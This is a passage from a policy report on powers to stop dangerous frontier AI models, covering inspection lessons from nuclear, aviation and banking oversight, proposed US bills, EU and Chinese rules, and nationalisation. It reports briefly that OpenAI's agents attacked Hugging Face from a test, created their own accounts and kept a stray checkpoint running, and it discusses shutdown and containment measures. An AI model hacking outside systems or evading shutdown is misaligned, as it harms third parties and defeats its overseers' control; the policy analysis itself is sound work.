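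NRC inspectors still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor. Less than half an inch of steel was left to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have discovered or prevented the damage. NRC staff had seen signs of the leak, such as rust, but had not understood what they meant. The operator later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information.

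OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they saw their agents' messages but missed their significance. An outside evaluator might have done the same, although one who had seen the same behaviour at another developer would have been more likely to recognise it.

Bank examiners work mostly with records, as evaluators at an AI developer would. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest American banks. They can examine any part of a bank's business and question its staff under oath. About 65 of them were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the traders' results out of some reports, and that the examiners had not pressed for the missing results. The examiners also received reports that the traders were repeatedly breaking the bank's risk limits,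 but did not follow up.

An AI developer's records could overwhelm examiners even more easily. Spending one minute on each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review of its hacking tests would take an evaluator about 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Evaluators would need their own software to search the records and the freedom to choose what to look for. If they relied on summaries from the company, they could miss whatever the company left out, as the examiners at JPMorgan did.

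### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it let authorised Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf. These employees knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid and managed them. In a 2016 company survey, which congressional investigators later made public, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

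Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf worked on the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who were deciding how much training airline pilots would need. MCAS forced down the noses of two aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work.

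AI regulators may be tempted to let developers' employees check their own company's models, as the FAA let Boeing's employees check its aircraft, because most people who can test a frontier model work for a developer. An auditor under the Illinois law is more independent than Boeing's employees were, but less independent than an NRC inspector, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. Boeing's changes to MCAS also show the risk of relying on a single approval. Internal models change much more often than aircraft, so an evaluator has to keep checking them.

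Nuclear and aviation inspectors can compare a pressure reading or a wing's strength with a detailed standard. AI evaluators cannot do the same because regulators have not agreed how long an AI agent may safely work alone or how well a company must monitor it. Nuclear and aviation regulators can also act on what their inspectors find. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. An evaluator who found a dangerous internal model at an American developer could do little more than warn the company and perhaps the government.

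## What power to stop a model could a law give, short of ownership?

At the end of 2026, no American statute clearly gave officials a direct power to stop a dangerous model, but Congress could pass one that did. Legislators were considering measures that ranged from letting victims sue a developer to forbidding companies to train certain models. These measures differ in how much officials must know. A court can judge a harm after it has happened, and a licensing office can make the developer show that a model is safe, but an official who wants to block a particular model has to find out about the danger in time.

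The November elections improved the chances of a new law. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

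Trump wrote in September that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. His administration has opposed even mild rules. In February it told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that mainly required safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

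### Liability and a duty of care

Someone harmed by a product can already sue its maker for carelessness, but may first have to persuade a judge that the company owed them a duty to be careful. A statute could settle that question for AI. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design the most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms from Reuters. The senators had not published the text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue under the new duty or only the government could enforce it.

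American judges often assess carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under it, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose better network controls would cost a developer $20 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 1% to 0.5%. The controls would prevent $50 million of damage on average, so a developer that went without them would be careless.

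Liability law is a good fit for a government that knows little about new models, because the developer, which knows most, decides how careful to be and pays damages if it chooses badly. A victim can also sue over a model that was never on sale. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant if such a law had been in force in July.

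A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. On average, the harm is $10 billion but the company would pay only $1 billion, so it has reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the danger justifies. Congress could narrow this gap by making developers buy insurance, as it does with nuclear plant operators. Lawsuits also take years, and victims have to find out whose model attacked them, which Hugging Face learned only from OpenAI.

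Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

### Orders to correct a fault

A correction order lets a developer carry on if it repairs a particular fault. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would license outside verifiers, includes such a power for emergencies. The commerce secretary could restrict one use of a model, or restrict the model until a named safeguard was in place. If a repair would remove the danger, the order would have to describe the repair. Anthropic got no such written explanation in June, when the Commerce Department restricted its models.

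The verifiers would also recommend corrections to the largest developers, and the department would write rules on when a correction becomes mandatory.

Officials can justify a correction more easily if a published standard already exists. Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework on 7 October that would have NIST write standards for frontier models, including for agents that escape from test environments. Government testers and outside groups would test the models continuously. An aide said penalties would emerge from later discussions, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework is not yet a bill, but Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and may chair it from January.

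An order to correct a fault puts little burden on the developer when the repair is easy. But officials have to know about the fault and understand it well enough to say what would fix it, and some faults have no known fix. For example, nobody knows how to make a model resist every jailbreak, so an order to do so would amount to a ban.

### Power to block a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's training, internal use and release if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be foreseeable and material, and meet the same thresholds as in California's law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute to the harm by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control.

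In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning, and it would bind the developer on receipt. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restrictions, the secretary would have to make written findings and issue a final order lasting 90 days, which he could renew on fresh findings. A company that disobeyed could have to pay $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

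The secretary needs information to use this power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to him within 72 hours.

Even with such a warning in July, the secretary might not have been able to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did far less than $1 billion of damage, so he would have had to argue that they might soon do far worse. The bill sets no minimum probability, so lawyers could dispute whether a 5% chance was enough. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but officials could act only on very large dangers, a mismatch that *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises.

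The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent some repeats of the June order, but officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as a customer's ties to a foreign army.

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill with similar thresholds, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge can act within a day if the danger is clear. But early evidence is usually patchy, and the department might lose time it did not have while trying to persuade the judge. After its experience in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring the secretary to get a judge's approval. The Senate negotiators instead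 discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models and letting companies challenge the decision in court afterwards, but they were still arguing about who would run the tests.

The FRONTIER Act has been before two House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, it would override state laws on developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published a plan on 19 November to let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues write that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. The bill appeals to Republicans and the industry largely because it would set a single national rule, so Trahan's version may please Democrats but lose the Republican votes it needs.

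On the same day, three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of a new bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Licensing

If officials have only the power to block a model, a developer can go ahead by telling them nothing. Licensing prevents this by requiring the developer to satisfy officials first.

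The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would require developers that used more than a set amount of computing to submit a model to the Energy Department for testing before putting it on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill does not clearly require the model to pass. The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, but Solender reported that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections.

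Suppose a licensing office reviews 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones, so the office would block eight dangerous models and nine safe ones. Without licensing, if officials could only block models they learned were dangerous, and they learned about half of them, they would stop five and block no safe ones. Licensing would therefore stop three more dangerous models, but it would also wrongly block nine safe ones and delay the other 81. That might be justified if each dangerous model could kill thousands of people, and unjustified if most could do only minor harm.

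Like the June order, a licence to sell would miss models that stay inside the company. Dario Amodei wants checks to begin earlier. His outline of 30 November would require risk assessments before a developer trained an advanced model or used one internally, and let the government block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Before training, when there is no model to test, officials could examine the developer's security, its planned safeguards and the abilities of its previous model.

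Some Democrats would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models do the first two to some degree, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how courts read the definition. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit self-improving models until safeguards are in place. The president calls the danger a hoax and is very unlikely to sign either bill.

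Licensing also creates a risk of favouritism. Transformer reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that Trump's June order on voluntary testing was already building the machinery for a licensing system, and called it "egregious" that the administration would classify the details. Published criteria and written decisions would reduce that risk, though some tests would have to stay secret.

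### A required means of shutdown

An order to stop a model is useless if its developer can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

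Lieu and Moran's AI kill switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but it probably would not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model, and the attack began in a test.

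Stopping a model is also harder than the word "switch" suggests. In July, OpenAI found a stray checkpoint still in use nine days after it had stopped its tests. To comply properly with a shutdown order, a developer would need a current list of every running copy, a way to cut off agents that had made their own accounts, and regular drills. These would be useful whoever gave the order, including the company's own executives.

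The required equipment and drills would be cheap compared with training a model, but shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depended on could be very expensive. An unnecessary shutdown might do more damage than the fault that prompted it. Officials would therefore have to know who used the model as well as what was wrong with it. The bill's power to order a slowdown might help, because a developer could cut off risky uses first.

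The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before January, when he takes the fourth-highest post in the House Democratic leadership. His new post should at least help him get a vote on the bill in 2027.

### Control of chips and data centres

Officials can find a large data centre without knowing anything about the model it is training. A law could make data centre owners report very large training runs and disconnect a customer when officials order it. Peter Barnett argues that such a law would work best before training ends, because a finished model needs few chips to run. The owner could stop a training run within minutes, though the developer could later resume it from a saved checkpoint.

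In late 2026, the chip bills most likely to pass were aimed at China instead. Lau and colleagues describe efforts to add several of them to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

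Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. A president finds that bill hard to veto because the armed forces depend on it. When Trump vetoed it in 2020, Congress overrode him.

Export controls on chips could slow a foreign developer that American officials cannot order to stop. They would not restrain OpenAI or Anthropic, and they fail if officials approve too many exceptions. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. That many chips would be enough for several of the large training runs Barnett describes, if the chips were comparable. Smuggling and more efficient training methods would weaken even a strict ban.

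### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are inadequate, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model through an ordinary account or with access to the source code. It can appoint outside experts to help. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine under the AI Act of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

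The Commission can also get warnings from independent scientists, and according to Transformer it appointed a panel of 60 in the summer. The panel gives it a source of information besides the developer, but the scientists will mostly know about models that are already on sale. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If the Commission kept a dangerous American model off the European market, the developer could still use it in California. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence about how quickly it would use them.

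China requires something closer to a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Local officials review the application before national officials decide. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. By March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services.

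The Chinese system shows that a government can review hundreds of products without stopping an industry from growing. It is weaker evidence that a government can review models for dangerous abilities, because the standard mainly concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful or unreliable answers. Officials can check these much more easily than whether a model could run a cyberattack. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, and registration gives officials no way to recall weights that a developer has published.

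### Objections to stronger powers

A law may be out of date before it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Even at the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, in two years a developer could match a model trained at today's threshold with about a ninth of the computing, and the law would not cover the new model. This is a better reason to let officials lower the threshold, or to add tests of what a model can do, than to have no law, because once Congress has created an emergency power, an official can use it within hours.

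How much a law would hurt American competitiveness depends heavily on its provisions. Transformer reports that Neo Research, an AI safety group in Asia, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about three to six months behind the Western frontier in general ability and hacking risk. A 90-day wait before each new model could help build the next might use up much of that lead, unless China agreed to a similar limit or chip controls slowed its developers too. An emergency power that officials rarely used would do far less harm. The industry group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

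Officials' lack of expertise is a more serious problem, because it could lead them to block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Congress could pay for better staff. An early draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have given the government's testing centre $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. Outside verifiers would also help, but they would compete with the government and developers for the same few specialists.

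New rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals, who find lawyers and audits harder to afford. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that audits could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed verifiers only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so no ordinary start-up would need one. Requiring a license before training would be harder on newcomers, who would have to pay for it before they had anything to sell.

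Free speech may be the hardest objection for an American law to overcome. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech, and judges are especially suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance. The government's best reply is that it wants to stop a model from breaking into computers, which is conduct rather than opinion. That reply is stronger when an order stops an agent from acting than when it stops a developer from publishing a model's weights.

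The FRONTIER Act adds to this problem by largely preventing courts from reviewing a provisional order for up to 45 days. A developer could argue that the act itself was unconstitutional, but might have to wait to challenge a particular order. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision by a judge. Anthropic's proposal to go to a judge first would be safer on this point, though slower.

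The table compares the options as they stood in early December 2026.

| Option | What officials must know | Stages it reaches | Speed | Main cost | Likely failure | Closest proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and duty of care | Nothing beforehand; victims must trace the harm | Any stage, once someone is harmed | Years | Lawsuits and excessive caution | The damage exceeds what the company can pay | Senate draft, no published text; two bills on hacking by agents |
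| Correction order | The fault and a workable repair | Any stage before copies escape | Days to weeks | Usually small | No repair exists | FRONTIER Act, in committee; Cantwell's framework, not yet a bill |
| Blocking power | That a particular model is very dangerous | Any stage before copies escape; release only in the Senate draft | Hours, or longer if a judge must agree first | Lost sales and research if officials are wrong | Officials find out too late, or the danger falls below the threshold | FRONTIER Act, in committee; Senate draft; Anthropic's draft |
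| Licensing | How to judge the developer's evidence | Release, or training and internal use under a stricter law | Weeks or months, but before the harm | Delay for every model, including safe ones | Tests miss dangers, or officials favour friends | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, no vote yet; Amodei's outline |
| Required shutdown | Which system to stop and who relies on it | Models on offer to others, under the current bill | Minutes to days | Disruption for users | The developer misses a copy | AI Kill Switch Act, in committee |
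| Chip and data centre controls | Where the chips are and who uses them | Mainly training | Minutes for a host; years for export limits | Lost chip sales and slower research | Smuggling, exceptions and more efficient training | Additions to the defence bill, with support from both parties' House leaders |

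## Would nationalisation do better?

Nationalisation would let the American government decide what to do with a dangerous model without a separate law for each kind of order. Officials would still have to find out that the model was dangerous. Although OpenAI owned the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not know for over a week what its agents were doing.

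### Where control ends and ownership begins

A regulator can forbid some things and require others, but the company's owner decides everything else. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, defines ownership in roughly this way, as the remaining power to decide. That power matters because no law or contract can cover every situation in advance. If a developer's staff discover a danger that no law mentions, nationalisation would let the government, rather than a regulated company, choose the response.

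Governments can exert considerable control over AI companies without owning them. In August 2024, the researchers who proposed the term "soft nationalisation" listed 13 sets of measures, from contracts and inspections to government directors on company boards and official approval for large training runs. They predicted that the American government would combine more of these as its security worries grew, and would take ownership only as a last resort. One reason was that Google and Microsoft were each worth over $1 trillion and had built their plans around AI, so a takeover would be very disruptive.

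The events of 2026 mostly fit the prediction. Officials tested models before release, reportedly chose some of the customers, cut off foreigners' access and shut one developer out of defence work, but they did not take over any company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that developers will end up like defence contractors, which are privately owned but do secret work and serve the government first in a crisis.

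However, the prediction is hard to disprove, because if a contract, an inspection and a board seat all count as soft nationalisation, almost anything the government does will confirm it. Government control also did not build up steadily. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule, and the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days. The claim about a last resort remains untested, because nothing in 2026 was bad enough to make a takeover look necessary. When officials discussed owning shares, they talked mainly about sharing the profits, and OpenAI was among those proposing it.

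### The case for a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state-led AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to start one by 2027 or 2028, as AI approached superintelligence. Developers would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps under something like defence contracts, so the government might direct the work without owning the companies. He thought start-ups could not protect their weights from Chinese spies, and that a company's chief executive should not command a technology of such military importance. He preferred a military-style chain of command under an elected president, with the checks that American institutions have developed over two centuries.

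A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also supports the argument about spies. It found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at practically any intellectual task.) A single project would also have fewer sites to guard.

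But the government could help several companies protect their weights without owning any of them, and a project that held all the best models would be an even more attractive target. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a secret military programme, yet Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy.

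A better argument is that one owner could end the race between American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each have reason to press on if they expect the other to do so. A government that owned both could slow both down without negotiating or worrying about competition law. But it could also speed up development by pooling their chips. If it combined three developers with 100,000 chips each, the new project could train a model on 300,000.

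Other supporters care more about who has a right to the technology. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Senator Bernie Sanders says the public deserves a share because developers built their models from the writing, art and code of millions of people. Voters can also remove a president but not Sam Altman. This is a good argument for public control over the largest decisions, but it does not show that public managers would run the research more safely.

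In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that the state should do a job itself when a contractor could save money in harmful ways that no contract can prevent. A private prison, for example, might hire worse guards. AI safety has the same problem, because no contract could have specified how carefully OpenAI's staff should respond to the alarm of 27 June. But the theory favours private companies when innovation matters greatly, as it does in AI. It therefore supports using public inspectors more than using public researchers.

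### Conditions for a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised government AI project safer if one happens, based partly on interviews with experts. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development.

Several of them concern reporting bad news. Technical staff would report dangers at regular intervals, whenever the project scaled up its computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers could stay anonymous by sending a representative to argue for them.

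Both staff and leaders could stop the work in an emergency. The project would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse permission, and auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' claims. Other staff would follow foreign AI programmes, develop ways to verify an international agreement, and set limits on how far AI could take over the project's own research.

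Congress could require most of this from private developers too, so these features are not really advantages of nationalisation. The board might also prove less independent than it looks, as the FTC did when Trump dismissed its Democratic commissioners.

### The case against

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, give one of the most careful arguments on the other side. In their summary for Forethought, a research organisation, they say it is very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate too much power.

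Nationalisation could remove a developer's ability to refuse government demands. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the dispute over its two limits, officials could punish the company, but they had to do so in public and defend themselves in court. In a government project, they could order employees to remove such limits and replace anyone who objected. Aschenbrenner is right that a private chief executive is also a poor guardian of so much power, but a president who controlled the only frontier project would have that power in addition to the army, the intelligence agencies and the prosecutors.

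Nationalisation would make outside criticism harder. A classified project would prompt few open letters or independent investigations like those of 2026, and staff who spoke to a journalist could go to prison. The project would also have no American rival to learn from, as Anthropic learned from OpenAI's mistakes.

Government ownership has kept dangers hidden before. The Energy Department owned Rocky Flats, a Colorado factory that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, and was responsible for both producing weapons and overseeing safety at its plants. In 1989 the FBI, investigating environmental crimes, had to raid the department's factory to find out what was happening there. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, later pleaded guilty.

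The best engineers might also leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier developer to imagine how a takeover would go. The government orders a company to remove a model's refusals. The staff obey, but take twice as long as usual, and three or four important people resign, probably starting with alignment researchers. Others have to learn their work, investors become nervous, and the government rescues the company in return for seats on its board, but by then someone else has the best models.

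This is a thought experiment with no data behind it, and it assumes that staff can join a rival. If the government took over every American developer, staff would have fewer places to go. But many leading researchers are rich enough to stop working, and the first to leave might be those most concerned about safety. The Manhattan Project attracted outstanding scientists, but it did so during a world war, when most of them feared Hitler. A similar emergency might persuade AI researchers to stay.

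Nationalisation could also intensify the race with China. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a faster American project might widen the US lead enough to reduce competitive pressure, or might prompt China to speed up. According to the Cairo Review, each country already tends to see the other's ties with its developers as preparation for war. An openly state-owned American project would make that interpretation much easier to believe.

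China has not nationalised its leading developers, although its government could do this much more easily than Washington could. The Cairo Review explains that Chinese officials steer companies through registration rules, public contracts and access to computing, partly because a takeover might drive away talented staff. A government that can already influence a company in these ways has less to gain from owning it.

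Finally, officials in charge of a nationalised project would still depend on its engineers to tell them about dangers. NASA owned the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets had advised against going ahead in the cold. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about that advice.

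An international project would avoid giving one president all the power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers such a project to the alternatives it considers feasible. It concedes that the project could be more bureaucratic and fall behind competitors, and that more participants could make secrets harder to protect.

### What the Constitution allows

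A president could not nationalise OpenAI by executive order alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman that power.

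In an opinion that judges still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had decided against letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, which counted against Truman. A president who seized an AI developer might have a similar problem. The Defense Production Act once included a power to take property for national defence, but Congress let it expire in 1953.

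A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but nobody has tested whether it could apply to a data centre or a model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might also use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the effect could be much the same as nationalisation. She adds that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

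Even with a statute, the government would have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment bars it from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reported in June that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. By October OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Buying both at those prices would cost about $2.4 trillion, roughly a third of annual federal spending.

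The government would have to pay compensation even if it took only the weights. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and a developer's weights and training methods are among the most valuable trade secrets in the world. The government could take them first and argue about the price later, but courts generally ignore any fall in value that a seizure itself causes. Taxpayers might therefore pay what the company was worth before the seizure, even if its best researchers left because of it.

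By contrast, the government doesn't normally have to compensate a company for forbidding a dangerous use of its property. A carefully written blocking order would therefore be much cheaper than a takeover, although a developer might still sue if the order destroyed most of a model's value.

### Buying a share

The government could own part of a developer instead. It took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, without seats on the board. CoinGape reported that when TIME magazine asked Trump about doing the same with OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might".

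OpenAI has suggested that it and other large American AI companies each put 5% of their shares into a public fund. The fund would be modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government Amid IPO Race*, which relayed the Financial Times. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* valued OpenAI's 5% at about $42.6 billion in July and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration.

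A shareholder with 5% of a company and no board seat can't demand a model's test results or stop a training run. The stake could also make officials less willing to restrain the company. Thubron (2026) reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that critics worry the government would be both shareholder and regulator. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $70 billion. If officials delayed a model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the public fund would lose $7 billion. Officials already have some reason to want AI companies to prosper, since the companies pay taxes and employ voters, but few regulators can see the cost of a decision so precisely.

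Special voting rights matter more than the size of the stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got a board seat. A golden share in a frontier developer could let the government veto the publication of weights. A government director could ask about internal models, but would mostly see what managers chose to show the board.

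Sanders wants much more. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate in June, would make companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue issue enough new shares for the public to own half. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who owned 10% of it would then own 5%. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI work first. The bill calls this a tax, and the government does not normally compensate people for taxes. The companies would very likely argue in court that it was actually a seizure.

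A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The directors could put public safety ahead of profit without being liable to other shareholders. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone.

Sanders said the public must be able to slow AI down, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But his bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. That could stop the commission from slowing OpenAI and Anthropic together, which is the most useful thing a common owner could do for safety. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. Democrats gained seats in November, but Trump could veto the bill.

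### What ownership would add

The table compares full ownership with a strong law that includes inspectors, licensing and an emergency power to block a model.

| Need | What a strong law could supply | What ownership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reports, audits and inspectors with access to records | A right to see everything, but no better understanding of it |
| Authority | Power to act on the dangers that the law describes | Power to decide about anything, including dangers nobody foresaw |
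| Means | Orders that the developer's engineers carry out | Direct command of the same engineers, if they stay |
| Will | Duties that bind officials as well as companies | No rivalry between American developers, but a stake in the project's success |

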